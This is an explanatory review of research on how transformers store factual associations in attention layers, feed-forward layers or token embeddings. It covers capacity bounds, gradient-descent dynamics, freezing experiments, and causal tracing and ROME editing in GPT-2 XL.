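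With equal numbers of parameters, the attention-only and standard models performed almost equally well. In two pairs of runs, the gap between them was small and nearly the same. In a third pair, the attention-only model did better, but the standard model had become unstable near the end of training. Because it was deeper, the attention-only model needed about twice as much computation per token as the standard model with the same number of parameters.

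The gap also shrank with training, as it did for Allen-Zhu and Li. Between models with equal parameter counts, it was 0.046 nats after 5 billion tokens, 0.019 after 30 billion and 0.0055 after 105 billion. Each figure comes from a separately trained pair of models. At a fixed 31.5 billion tokens, the gap stayed near 0.02 nats as the models grew from 16 million to 57 million parameters, not counting embeddings. No model in the study had more than 87 million parameters in total, so the result may not hold for large language models.

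Ndubuaku and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to recall from the weights, but their evidence is mixed. They predicted the gap would be largest on answers to memorisation exercises, but it was largest on the questions at the start of each document, where the model has little earlier text to use. By 105 billion tokens, the attention-only model was slightly ahead on the memorisation answers. They revised their explanation and predicted a gap of 0.02 to 0.05 nats on educational web pages, where the model has to predict more of the text from little context. The measured gap was 0.040.

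That successful prediction supports a link between feed-forward layers and text with little context. But it does not isolate facts, because predicting the opening words of a question also depends on grammar and common phrases. Allen-Zhu and Li's random biographies measure factual storage more directly.

### Why the best ratio depends on the task

Language models do more than recall facts, so their attention and feed-forward parameters may not be fully interchangeable even if both can store facts. *Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture* (2025) varied the ratio of feed-forward to attention parameters in language models and found a U-shaped relationship with training loss, which was higher when either part was too small. The paper also notes that attention's share of the parameters has fallen as recent open models, such as the LLaMA and Qwen families, have grown. Neither result measures factual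 storage, since training loss covers everything a model predicts.

Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained transformers on a pure memorisation task with 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits each, some of which appeared much more often than others. The models predicted each bit from the ones before it. Capacity grew linearly with the total number of parameters, at about 0.5 bits per parameter in one-layer models and 1 bit in 12-layer models. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Allen-Zhu and Li, because Nguyen, Norman and Reddy counted a sequence as memorised at 90% accuracy.

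In a separate experiment with one-layer models, Nguyen and colleagues varied the number of heads, the width of each head and the width of the feed-forward layer. Loss rose sharply when the feed-forward layer was narrower than the embedding dimension, but making it wider than that helped only a little. A large attention layer could not make up for a very narrow feed-forward layer in this task.

The task may explain the difference from the recall experiments of Nichani and colleagues. Additive recall can answer every query when relations have separate answer sets, but the next bit of a random sequence depends on the combination of all the earlier bits. The trained heads mostly read fixed positions whatever the sequence, and when they do, the attention output is a linear function of the earlier bits. A linear function of at most 99 bits has too few inputs to fit thousands of random sequences,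 so the model needs a nonlinear feed-forward layer.

A component swap supports this explanation. Nguyen and colleagues trained one-layer models on one set of sequences, then on a second set until the models had forgotten the first. They then restored the feed-forward weights from the first round of training and kept the new attention weights. Without further training, the models predicted the first set with above-chance accuracy, so the restored feed-forward weights held information about those sequences.

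## Where does training put the facts when both places are available?

Nichani and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist for storing the facts in attention or in the feed-forward layer (Theorems 3 and 4), but gradient descent may not find either set. It changes all the weights at once, each in the direction that reduces the current error, and changes them very little once the error is small. Suppose the score of "Paris" is the sum of a contribution from attention and one from the feed-forward layer, and the feed-forward contribution grows ten times as fast. By the time the model answers correctly, the feed-forward layer supplies about nine tenths of the score, and almost no error remains to drive further changes in attention. Where a fact is stored can therefore depend on which component learns faster, even if both have room for it.

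### A fixed association goes to the feed-forward layer

In *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, Chen, Bruna and Bietti found such a difference in speed. Their sequences consist of 65 different characters, with statistics taken from Shakespeare, and an extra noise token. One character serves as the trigger. For each sequence of 256 tokens, they draw a new target character, and after every trigger comes either the target or the noise token, with equal probability. The sequence ends with the trigger, and the model must predict the next token. If the trigger is "q" and the target is "e", a shortened sample looks like this:

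> t, h, q, e, r, q, noise, o, q, e, n, q → e or noise

The best possible prediction gives the target and the noise token a probability of one half each. The model has to copy the target from the prompt, because the target changes with every sequence. The link between the trigger and the noise token never changes, so the weights can store it.

The experiment used a two-layer transformer with $d = 256$, fixed random embeddings and a ReLU feed-forward layer after each attention layer. Unlike Nichani and colleagues' model, it has a bypass around attention, so the last feed-forward layer receives the trigger's own vector directly. Within about five training steps, the model gave the noise token a probability close to 1. It took longer to learn to copy the target, and the noise token's probability then settled near 0.5.

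With the second feed-forward layer removed, the trained model predicted the target with a probability of about 0.98. The deletion took away one of the two answers and left the other intact, which makes it easier to interpret than a general drop in recall. The second attention layer had learned to attend to the targets that followed earlier triggers and not to the noise tokens.

The stored link is much simpler than a set of facts. The loss counts only the last position, which always holds the trigger, so the feed-forward layer never has to tell inputs apart. Its output favoured the noise token for every input character. Another of their experiments used more varied associations, based on which character tends to follow which in the text. With the total number of parameters fixed, models with smaller feed-forward layers had a higher loss on these associations after 100 training steps.

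### Why the value matrix learns more slowly

To explain the difference, Chen and colleagues analysed the first gradient step in a simplified model that adds the output scores of one attention layer and one linear feed-forward layer. The embeddings are perpendicular, and all trainable weights start at zero. Let $N$ be the number of ordinary tokens, $T$ the prompt length, $n$ the number of training sequences, $\alpha$ the probability of noise after a trigger and $\eta$ the learning rate.

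For each training sequence, gradient descent updates a matrix by adding the outer product of an error vector and the matrix's input. The error vector raises the score of the token that came next and slightly lowers the others. The feed-forward matrix and the value matrix have the same error vector, so the difference between their updates comes from their inputs.

The feed-forward matrix reads the last position, which always holds the trigger. A fraction $\alpha$ of the sequences continue with the noise token, and their updates all strengthen the link from the trigger to that token. The other updates are spread over $N$ different targets. After one step, the noise token's score is higher than every other token's by about $\eta\alpha$, with a sampling error of about $\eta\sqrt{\log N / n}$.

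The value matrix receives an average of the whole prompt, because untrained attention gives every token the same weight. Each of the $N$ tokens makes up only about $1/N$ of this average. The noise token's lead is therefore only about $\eta\alpha/N$, and random differences between prompts can hide it. The bound on the sampling error is of order

$$\eta\left(\sqrt{\left(\frac{1}{TN} + \frac{1}{N^2}\right)\frac{\log N}{n}} + \frac{\log N}{n}\right)$$

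This falls below the lead only when $n$ is at least about $N$, up to a logarithmic factor. The feed-forward matrix needs only about $\log N$ sequences.

With 65 tokens and $\alpha = 1/2$, the lead is $0.5\eta$ in the feed-forward matrix and about $0.008\eta$ in the value matrix. A higher learning rate for the value matrix would increase its lead and its sampling error by the same factor.

The early advantage can become permanent because both components learn from the same remaining error. If the model gives the noise token probability $p$, both matrices strengthen the link in proportion to $\alpha - p$. Once the feed-forward layer has raised $p$ to $\alpha$, the value matrix stops strengthening the link. With unlimited data, the next step then adjusts the query-key weights to increase attention to tokens that follow a trigger, and among those, to the target over the noise.

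Chen and colleagues found that when there is no feed-forward layer and the value matrix has to hold the link, the matrix stores the noise in the single direction with the smallest nonzero singular value and the copying rule in the other $N - 1$. One direction is enough because the score of the noise token does not depend on the target. They proved this for two ordinary tokens and $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.4. The full matrix predicts noise with probability $\alpha$, while its best rank-one approximation eventually predicts the right token almost every time. At least in this simplified setting, the feed-forward layer therefore stores the link in the full model because it learns it faster.

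### Facts depend on more than the last token

The theorem does not cover facts, so it does not show that they also go to the feed-forward layer. Chen and colleagues define a distributional association as a prediction that depends only on the last token. They class factual recall as in-context reasoning because it combines a subject and a relation from different places in the prompt. In "Paul Citroen is a native speaker of", "the" is a likely continuation based on the last word alone, whereas "Dutch" depends on the earlier words.

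The feed-forward layer largely loses its early advantage in the recall task of Nichani and colleagues. There, the layer receives the subject and the relation only through attention, and untrained attention mixes them with noise. Chen and colleagues note that their definition of an association could include information that attention has already moved to the last position. The step from "France" and "capital" to "Paris" would then count as an association, but their analysis of the first gradient step doesn't show which component would learn it.

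They also tested Pythia-1B, a pretrained language model with about a billion parameters. They used LASER, a method that replaces selected weight matrices with low-rank approximations, on its feed-forward weights. After the prompt "Madrid is located in", the probabilities of the five most likely words changed as follows:

| Next word | Full model | After truncation |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.499 | 0.027 |
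| Spain | 0.079 | 0.300 |
| a | 0.069 | 0.002 |
| southern | 0.023 | 0.044 |
| northern | 0.021 | 0.046 |

"Spain" became more likely partly because "the" became less likely and probabilities must add up to 1. If all the other words had kept their proportions, "Spain" would have risen to about 0.15. It rose to 0.30, so the truncation also favoured "Spain" over the other words.

The removed parts of the weights evidently promoted generic words, and the model could recall Spain without them. The fact could still be stored in feed-forward weights rather than in attention, because LASER keeps the strongest directions of each matrix it truncates and leaves other matrices alone. The full model also contained the fact, since it continued the prompt with "the north of Spain" and predicted "Spain" when the prompt ended in "the country of".

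### How a single memory fills up

Researchers have also analysed how training stores facts when only one component can hold them. These results can't show where training would put the facts if both components were available, but they show what makes each kind of storage easy or hard to learn.

Nichani and colleagues studied gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, in a single attention head without a softmax or a feed-forward layer. With perpendicular embeddings, the head eventually learns every fact. If there are many more subjects than relations, it first learns which answers go with each relation and ignores the subject, so it might answer a question about France's capital with a random capital. This happens because each relation appears in far more prompts than each subject, so its weights get larger updates. With 16 subjects, 4 relations and 8 answers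 per relation, the loss started near $\log 32$, the value for a random guess among all answers. It then plateaued near $\log 8$, the value for a random guess among the relation's answers, before falling to zero. A softmax head with random embeddings went through a similar stage. Neither model had a feed-forward layer, so the order in which they learned doesn't show whether such a layer would have stored the facts instead.

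Vural, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings*, compared an attention-only model with one that adds a feed-forward layer. Each prompt has $T$ random tokens, one of which carries an extra marker vector. The model must find the marked token and return its answer under a fixed one-to-one assignment of $N$ tokens to $N$ answers. The task involves no relation. The attention-only model stores the assignment in a trainable $d \times d$ value matrix. The other model stores it in the $d \times m$ output matrix of a feed-forward layer whose input weights stay frozen at random values. Training updates the query-key weights in both models.

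The analysis covers three gradient steps from zero:

1. Attention is uniform, so the storage matrix learns a weak link between the answer and every token in the prompt. Across many prompts, only the marked token is consistently linked to the answer.
2. These weak links let the query-key weights learn to recognise the marker.
3. Attention now reads the marked token, and the storage matrix learns the assignment.

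Longer prompts make the second step harder. The signal that teaches attention to find the marker shrinks in proportion to $1/T^2$, so it can disappear in the noise from random embeddings and a limited number of examples. With $n$ training examples and up to logarithmic factors, the attention-only model needs

$$d^2 \gtrsim \max\left(N,\; \frac{N^{2/3}\,T^{8/3}}{n^{4/3}}\right)$$

The model with a feed-forward layer needs $md \gtrsim N$. Unless the layer is extremely wide, it also needs

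$$md \gtrsim \frac{N\sqrt{m}\,T^2}{n}$$

With 10,000 tokens, 10,000 examples and prompts of length 100, the attention-only model needs a value matrix with 10,000 entries, about one per stored pair (all figures here ignore constants and logarithms). With $m = d^2$, a width that Vural and colleagues used in their experiments, the feed-forward model needs an output matrix with a million entries. With a million examples, it would need only 10,000. The feed-forward model needs the extra entries because its frozen random units add noise to the step in which attention learns to find the marker. When prompts are long and examples are scarce, a feed-forward layer can therefore be the harder place to store facts, at least early in training.

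Experiments with the three-step procedure broadly agreed with the formulas. For attention-only models with prompts about as long as the vocabulary, the number of entries needed grew as $N^{2.02}$ when $n$ was about $N \log N$. With $n$ about $N^{1.5}$, the exponent fell to 1.42, close to the predicted 1.32. These fits use the model size at which accuracy reaches 10% to 15%, whereas the theorem concerns nearly perfect recall.

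Vural and colleagues then trained attention-only models for 16 passes through the data with Adam, a standard training method. The required size fell to nearly one entry per fact, even for long prompts. Much of the penalty for prompt length may therefore apply only early in training. More examples still improved capacity, as did smaller batches.

### What attention learns around a feed-forward memory

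When the feed-forward layer already holds the facts, attention can learn to use them from very few examples. In *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, Huang and colleagues gave a one-layer model prompts such as "Albert Einstein → Germany, Isaac Newton → England, Marie Curie → ?". The model must infer the unstated relation, then use it to retrieve the answer. The prebuilt feed-forward layer can recover any member of a subject-relation-answer triple from the other two.

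The attention weights must indicate to the layer which country belongs to which person. If both pairs got equal attention, a relation that linked Einstein to England and Newton to Germany would score as high as the right one. In the prebuilt layer, each subject-answer pair raises its relation's score by the square of the total attention on its two tokens. With attention of 0.3 on each token of the first pair and 0.1 on each token of the second, the two correct pairs add $0.6^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.40$ to the right relation's score, while the two swapped pairs add $0.4^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.32$ to the swapped relation's score. Huang and colleagues proved that fine-tuning produces this pattern, with equal attention within each pair and unequal attention between pairs.

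Attention can learn from few examples to select facts that the feed-forward layer already holds. The number of examples needed grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of stored facts. In experiments, eight sequences were often enough, which is too few to have taught the model all the facts again.

Nguyen and colleagues found that attention can also learn something that helps a feed-forward layer store new material. When they switched a trained model to a new set of random bit sequences, accuracy dropped to chance but recovered much faster than it had risen during the original training. The largest one-layer model memorised some of the new sequences after one exposure.

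To find out what carried over to new sequences, they copied a one-layer model every 50 steps, froze the copy's attention and trained only its feed-forward layers on unseen sequences. Later copies reached higher accuracy. Early in training, a linear classifier using attention's output could also tell 1,000 new sequences apart with over 80% accuracy, while accuracy from the feed-forward output stayed well below 50%. Attention had apparently learned a general way to represent a sequence. Comparing the copies does not completely isolate the effect of attention, because later copies also started with feed-forward weights that had trained for longer.

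### Freezing one component

A component frozen before training cannot learn any facts, although it still passes signals through its random weights. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, trained small language-model-style transformers to memorise 262,144 random key-value pairs with 512 possible values. They compared a standard model with three restricted versions. They also tested retrieval, in which the model finds a key in the prompt and copies its value, so the weights do not need to store the pair.

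| Model | Trainable parameters for memorisation | Memorised pairs | Retrieval from the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 790,400 | 100% | 100% |
| Frozen feed-forward layers | 394,880 | 19% | 100% |
| Frozen query and key weights | 724,352 | 69% | 97% |
| Fixed random attention pattern | 724,736 | 67% | 11% |

Freezing the feed-forward layers reduced memorisation the most and did not harm retrieval. But it also halved the number of trainable parameters, which would lower capacity wherever the facts were stored. If each remaining parameter had stored as much as in the standard model, accuracy would have been about 50%. Actual accuracy was 19%, which corresponds to 1.13 bits per trainable parameter compared with 2.98 in the standard model, so the number of parameters alone does not account for the loss.

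Freezing the query and key weights cut the number of trainable parameters by only 8% but lowered accuracy by 31 percentage points. The value weights could still train, so the drop does not measure how many pairs the value weights hold. It suggests that trained attention patterns help the rest of the network memorise. Dong and colleagues conclude that attention and feed-forward layers work together, and that the feed-forward layers have the larger role.

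Freezing a layer, like removing it before training, shows only what the other parts can learn without it. The embeddings were also trained, and Ravfogel and colleagues found that embeddings can hold facts themselves. A more direct test would fix the embeddings, train both the attention and feed-forward layers on subject-relation facts, and then swap each component separately.

Attention plays a larger role in other comparisons. Dana and colleagues trained attention-only models and models with the same total number of parameters that had one head and a feed-forward layer. Accuracy grew linearly with parameter count in the attention-only models but not in the others.

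When Garcia and colleagues measured accuracy on the training facts instead of fact-adaptive accuracy, their hand-built layers differed less in capacity. The gap narrowed most for the weakest layers, including the NTK construction, perhaps because attention had learned some of the facts that those layers did not supply.

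## Can the facts be stored in the token embeddings instead?

A model with trainable embeddings can store facts in them as well as in its attention and feed-forward layers. Each token has its own row of $d$ numbers in the embedding table, so facts about France can be stored in the row for "France" during training. Ravfogel and colleagues studied this in the version of the recall task where all relations share one pool of answers. They proved that a model can answer every query this way with a small feed-forward layer, and found that training produces much the same solution.

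### How one vector can hold several answers

In their Theorem 4.1, each answer has a code, a list of $6\log_2 S$ entries that are all $+1$ or $-1$. As in their attention-only version, a subject's embedding has one block per relation, which contains the code of the answer. A last entry is for the number of the relation, so the embedding length is

$$d = 6R\log_2 S + 1$$

(The statement of the theorem has a 4 where the proof has a 6.)

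Take Ann again, who was born in Paris and lives in Rome. To keep the vectors short, let the code for Paris be $(1, 1)$ and the code for Rome $(1, -1)$. "Born in" is relation 1 and "lives in" is relation 2. For the query (Ann, lives in), attention weights the two tokens equally and doubles the average, which gives the sum of their embeddings:

| | Block for "born in" | Block for "lives in" | Relation number |
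|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 |
| lives in | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 2 |
| Sum | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 2 |
| Penalty | 2 | 0 | |
| After the penalty | (0, 0) | (1, −1) | |

The feed-forward layer computes the penalty, which for block $\ell$ and relation $j$ is $f = 2|\ell - j|$. It then replaces every entry $v$ of the block by

$$[v - f]_+ - [-v - f]_+$$

where $[z]_+$ is $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. If the penalty is 0, the result is $v$. If the penalty is 2 or more, both brackets are 0, because $v$ is only $+1$ or $-1$. The layer adds up the blocks, and what remains is the code for Rome.

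Ben's two answers are Ann's swapped, so his embedding contains the same two codes in the opposite order, and the same weights return Paris for his home. The layer only selects a block and contains nothing about Ann, Ben or either city. Selecting a block requires a number of hidden units proportional to $R \log S$, whereas in the constructions with fixed embeddings, the layer had to grow with the number of facts, $SR$.

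The codes can be short because the right answer only has to rank first. Ravfogel and colleagues show that one can choose $S$ codes of this length so that no two have an inner product above $4.5\log_2 S$. The inner product of a code with itself is $6\log_2 S$, so the right answer always ranks first.

When relations have separate answer sets, as in the original task of Nichani and colleagues, the answer embeddings can store the facts. Ravfogel and colleagues give each subject a code in the first part of its vector and each relation a code in the second part. The vector for "Paris" is the vector for "France" plus the vector for "capital". Attention adds the two, so the model needs no feed-forward layer, and $d = 6\log_2(SR)$ is enough. This version requires every fact to have its own answer, since the vector for "euro" could not equal both France plus currency and Germany plus currency.

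### Where the parameters go

A $d$ of order $R\log S$ is a large saving over the fixed-embedding constructions only if the parameter count excludes the embedding table. The table has a row for every subject, and these rows contain about $6SR\log_2 S$ numbers in total. With 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, each row has 1,153 entries and the subjects' rows together have 4.7 million, or 72 per fact. The facts contain the same amount of information wherever they are stored, and this construction puts it in the table. Ravfogel and colleagues say that the total parameter count is similar to that of earlier constructions.

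Storing facts in the token embeddings mainly saves computation. A model reads only one row of the embedding table for each token, but it uses all the weights of a feed-forward layer for every token. Facts in the table still take up memory, but retrieving them takes almost no computation.

### What training does when the embeddings can change

Ravfogel and colleagues compared trainable and frozen embeddings on 4,096 subjects, with between 2 and 16 relations and random one-to-one answers. Attention was uniform, as in the proof, and the feed-forward layer had width $4d$. With trainable embeddings, a length of $d = 128$ was enough for perfect recall for every number of relations tested. With the subjects' embeddings frozen at random values, 16 relations required a length of 512, and therefore a feed-forward layer with 16 times as many parameters.

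At $d = 128$ the feed-forward layer has 131,072 parameters, or two per fact. Each fact in this dataset contains about 10.6 bits of information, so the layer would have to store 5.3 bits per parameter to hold them all. Allen-Zhu and Li's best models stored little more than 2 bits per parameter. Most of the facts must therefore have been stored outside this layer.

The required length also grew differently as the number of subjects rose from 128 to 32,768, with 8 relations and a criterion of 95% accuracy:

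| Embeddings | Feed-forward width | Effect on $d$ of doubling the subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Trainable | Either | Adds a constant |
| Frozen | Fixed at 64 | Roughly doubles it |
| Frozen | $4d$ | Multiplies it by about 1.4 |

The last two rows are what we would expect if the layer's weights store the facts. The layer's parameter count is proportional to $d$ when its width is fixed and to $d^2$ when its width is $4d$. In both cases, the parameter count must grow at least as fast as the number of subjects.

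The frozen models don't fully rule out storage in the embeddings, because only the input embeddings were frozen. The output embeddings are in a separate table that continued to train, so some of the facts could have been stored there instead of in attention or the feed-forward layer. Nichani and colleagues keep both tables fixed.

Three tests examined the internals of the trained models. In the first, Ravfogel and colleagues fitted a linear map for each relation to predict answers from the subject embeddings, then tried it on subjects they had left out of the fit. The answers are random, so information about other subjects doesn't help predict them. The maps were still almost always right when the model was large enough to store all the facts, which means that each subject's own embedding encoded its answers. With frozen embeddings, the maps did no better than chance.

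In the second test, the experimenters used these maps to compute the smallest change to a subject's vector that would replace one answer, such as Ann's home, with another. When they applied it, the model's output usually switched to the new answer for that relation and stayed the same for the others. They tried several simplified versions of each map and reported the best result for each model, so the scores are somewhat inflated. Still, the selectivity is hard to explain if the feed-forward layer looks up stored facts.

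The third was the swap test with new subject embeddings, in which the model gave many of the new answers without retraining. The experimenters drew new random answers and computed, for each subject, the embedding that the old maps would bring closest to those answers. The same procedure gave results near chance in models trained with frozen embeddings. Some errors were to be expected, because one vector of $d$ numbers cannot exactly match 16 answer vectors of $d$ numbers each.

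The trained embeddings can't consist of separate blocks as in the proof, because that would take 1,153 dimensions and the models worked with 128. The answers have to share dimensions, so each embedding is a superposition of them.

### Errors in models that are too small

If a subject's answers share too few dimensions, the selector should begin to confuse them. Ravfogel and colleagues predicted two families of error. The model might give the right subject's answer for the wrong relation, or it might give an answer that belongs to a neighbouring subject or lies close to the right answer in the embedding space. They trained models below capacity on 16 relations and classified every mistake. At lengths of 24, 32 and 48, between 84% and 89% of the errors belonged to one of these families, nearly all of them to the first. The table pairs models of similar accuracy:

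| Embeddings | $d$ | Accuracy | Errors with right subject, wrong relation | Median rank of the right answer when the model errs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 24 | 6% | 78% | 36 |
| Frozen | 128 | 7% | 10% | 124 |
| Trained | 48 | 59% | 84% | 3 |
| Frozen | 256 | 55% | 39% | 7 |

A random wrong answer would fall into this category 0.37% of the time. In the trained model with $d = 48$, the right answer received 36% of the probability on average and the same subject's other answers received 34% in total, as expected from a blurred selection.

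Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that the pattern of errors distinguishes the two kinds of storage, but it does so only by comparison. The frozen model with $d = 256$ also made such errors about a hundred times more often than chance. This would be expected of a lookup layer, because the stored inputs for facts about the same subject overlap and cause the most cross-talk. A high share of these errors in another model would therefore not by itself show that its embeddings hold the facts.

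### When the weights must hold facts anyway

Some questions limit what embeddings can do. To answer "Who is the mother of the wife of Ann's brother?", a model has to chain several facts. Suppose each token's embedding holds $b$ bits. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that a model that answers all such questions directly, without writing down the intermediate people, needs at least

$$(R-1)\,S\log_2\frac{S}{e} - (S+R)\,b$$

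bits in its attention and feed-forward weights. For 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, this is positive when $b$ is below about 158, and the weights then have to make up the difference. A second bound shows that with enough subjects, embeddings that hold all the direct facts are still not sufficient. The brother's name never appears as a token, so the model never looks up his embedding. Ann's embedding would have to contain the answers to all $R^k$ chains of $k$ relations, or the weights must hold some of the facts. If the model writes out each intermediate name, it fetches a new embedding at every step, and a length of order $R\log S + k$ is enough.

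### Embeddings that form a map

Slightly earlier work found that trained embeddings can hold memorised facts. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained models to memorise a star-shaped graph, with many separate paths of equal length leading out from a central node. The training data included every connection between neighbouring nodes, in both directions. They also trained the models to name the first node of a path given its last node, but only for 75% of the paths. On the remaining paths, the models reached up to 100% accuracy, on graphs of as many as 50,000 nodes.

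A memory that only looks up neighbours would make this very hard to learn, because the model would have to work back from the last node one step at a time, up to ten times, with no feedback until it had the whole chain right. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that the embeddings of nodes on the same path had moved close together, so the model could find the first node by its closeness to the last. In the simplest form of this "geometric memory", as they call it, the score that links two nodes is the inner product of their embeddings, whereas an associative memory needs a weight matrix between them.

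The clusters appeared even when the models trained only on neighbouring pairs, so the path questions did not cause them. A lack of room in the weights does not explain them either, because on small graphs the same architectures could memorise every connection with frozen embeddings and one trainable layer. The geometric solution is also not more compact, since for sparse graphs like these the two kinds of memory need about the same number of bits, within a factor of two.

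A geometric memory is also slower to learn. On a small star graph, it took about 100 steps of gradient descent, while an associative memory took two. Noroozizadeh and colleagues interpret earlier experiments by others as cases where a model first stores its data associatively and reorganises them later. The component that learns fastest may therefore not be where the facts are at the end of training. The researchers leave open why training goes on to build the geometry. They also suspect that transformers end up with a mixture of associative and geometric memory, because a simpler model with only embeddings learned cleaner maps.

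In the embeddings that Noroozizadeh and colleagues study, a node's position reflects its distance from nodes that never appeared next to it in training, so the embeddings contain information about the graph that the training data didn't state directly. Ravfogel and colleagues use random answers, which have no such pattern to infer, so Ann's embedding contains only the facts about Ann given in training. Noroozizadeh and colleagues consider the associative view sufficient for unrelated facts and think the geometric view is needed only when facts are interdependent. The evidence that ordinary subject-relation facts move into trainable embeddings therefore comes mainly from Ravfogel and colleagues.

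### Should a toy model have fixed embeddings?

Nichani and colleagues assume fixed random embeddings, which rules out this third option. They again argue that the embeddings serve the whole network, not just one memory. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026), which compares training methods on the same recall task, gives a more practical reason for fixing the embeddings, which is to isolate storage and retrieval from the rest of the architecture. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* assumes perpendicular embeddings for simplicity.

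The main objection to experiments with fixed embeddings is that the outcome changes when toy models train their embeddings, as real models do. The same architecture, trained on the same facts, uses its feed-forward layer as a selector when the embeddings are trained and apparently as a store when they are fixed. An experiment with fixed embeddings can therefore show how attention and the feed-forward layer divide the facts between them, but not whether either would hold the facts if the embeddings could. Nichani and colleagues list the role of the embeddings among their open questions, and ask whether some non-random choice of embeddings would allow more efficient constructions.

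Ravfogel and colleagues' main experiments do not answer the defence, however, because their embeddings have no other purpose that could compete with the facts for space in the vector. A further experiment comes closer, because its embeddings also had to help predict ordinary words. They trained a one-layer model with $d = 256$ on about 184,000 sentences expressing real facts about people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages. The model memorised 99.4% of a sample of the facts. Linear maps from the subjects' embeddings gave the right answer for 71% of unseen subjects, compared with 52% for maps from the transformer layer's output vectors. When every name was a single token, the figure rose above 97%.

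An embedding can evidently store facts while serving other uses, at least at this scale. But real facts are easier to guess than random ones because many people in the data have the same occupation or language. Part of the 71% may therefore not reflect stored facts. The model also had little room for facts outside the embeddings, because with a vocabulary of 12,752 words, the input and output tables contained about 6.5 million of its 7.3 million parameters.

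Names of several tokens are harder to store this way. If a model splits "Marie Curie" into two tokens, she has no row of her own in the table, and everyone else named Marie shares the row for "Marie". Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the superposition of answers could instead form at an intermediate layer, so that later layers would only have to select from it. But if the rows for "Marie" and "Curie" don't contain her answers, the attention or feed-forward weights of the earlier layers must add them once the model has read her full name. We would still need to determine which of those weights store the facts.

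## What do experiments on pretrained language models say about where facts are stored?

Researchers study a large pretrained language model by changing its activations or weights and measuring how its answers change, because they cannot rerun its training with some parts frozen, as they can with a toy transformer. The best-known experiments, from 2022 and 2023, used GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-J, a 2021 model with 6 billion. The results suggested that knowledge about subjects is mostly in the early and middle feed-forward layers, and that attention in higher layers then brings the requested attribute (this literature's word for the answer) to the last position.

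The idea that feed-forward layers are memories is slightly older. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster, Berant and Levy, 2021) treats each hidden unit as one memory entry. The unit's input weights are a key, which determines what activates it, and its output weights are the value it adds to the residual stream when active.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed a method called causal tracing to find the activations on which the recall of a fact depends. It runs the same prompt through the model three times:

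1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Space Needle is in downtown" as usual, and the experimenter saves every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle". The model loses much of the information about the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restoration run, the embeddings are just as noisy, but the experimenter resets one activation, at one token and one layer, to its value from the clean run. The model computes everything after that point normally.

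The indirect effect of the activation is the probability it recovers:

$$\text{IE} = P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise, one activation restored}) - P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise})$$

Repeating the third run for every token and layer produces a map of where restoration helps.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. The noise reduced the average probability of the right attribute from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the output of a single attention or feed-forward layer had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time when they compared the two types. The table gives the largest average effects:

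| What they restored | At which token | Probability recovered (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole residual stream at layer 15 | Last token of the subject | 8.7 |
| Feed-forward outputs of ten layers | Last token of the subject | 6.6 |
| Attention outputs of ten layers | Last token of the subject | 1.6 |
| Attention outputs of ten layers | Last token of the prompt | 8.0 |

An effect at the end of the prompt was expected, because the model has to output the attribute there. The large effect at the end of the subject's name was a new finding. At that point in the Space Needle example, the model has not yet processed the words that show the question is about a location.

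These effects could arise because the feed-forward layers look up the fact, or because they only identify the subject as the Space Needle and later layers supply the city. Meng and colleagues therefore added a severing test. They restored the residual stream at the last subject token but held the feed-forward outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then no longer helped, while restoring higher layers helped almost as much as before. When they held the attention outputs at their corrupted values instead, they saw no such difference between low and high layers. Recall must therefore depend on something the middle feed-forward layers do to the subject's representation. They may be retrieving facts about the subject, but their role could also include recognising the name.

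Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle feed-forward layers take in a representation of the subject and add its memorised properties to the stream, and that attention in higher layers then copies this information to the last position. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any given fact.

The maps for GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX looked similar to GPT-2 XL's, but in both models attention in the first few layers had a clearer effect at the last subject token. Meng and colleagues suggested that attention might store more of the facts in these models, or that it might have to gather the parts of the name within a layer or two because the models have fewer layers. Sometimes an earlier token in the name is the decisive one, as "Mitsubishi" was for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric. In a toy transformer with two layers, *Representation Shattering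 in Transformers* (2024) found higher tracing scores for the first feed-forward layer than for the second.

### Writing a new fact into a feed-forward layer

Causal tracing changes activations, so it gives only indirect evidence about weights. Meng and colleagues tested the weights with an editing method called ROME, which treats the output matrix $W$ of one feed-forward layer as a linear associative memory whose inputs are the layer's hidden activations. Garcia and colleagues later compared ROME and other editing methods with swapping a whole layer.

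Suppose we want the model to answer that the Space Needle is in Paris. ROME first computes a key $k$, the average hidden activation at the last token of "Space Needle" over a set of texts that end with the name. It then searches for a value $v$, an output of the layer that would make the model answer "Paris" without changing its general description of the Space Needle. Finally, it replaces $W$ with

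$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{k^\top C^{-1} k}$$

where $C$ measures how hidden activations vary over a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying the new matrix by $k$ gives exactly $v$. The change is a single outer product, as in the simplest associative memory, and $C^{-1}$ chooses the version that causes the least squared error on the other pairs in the memory.

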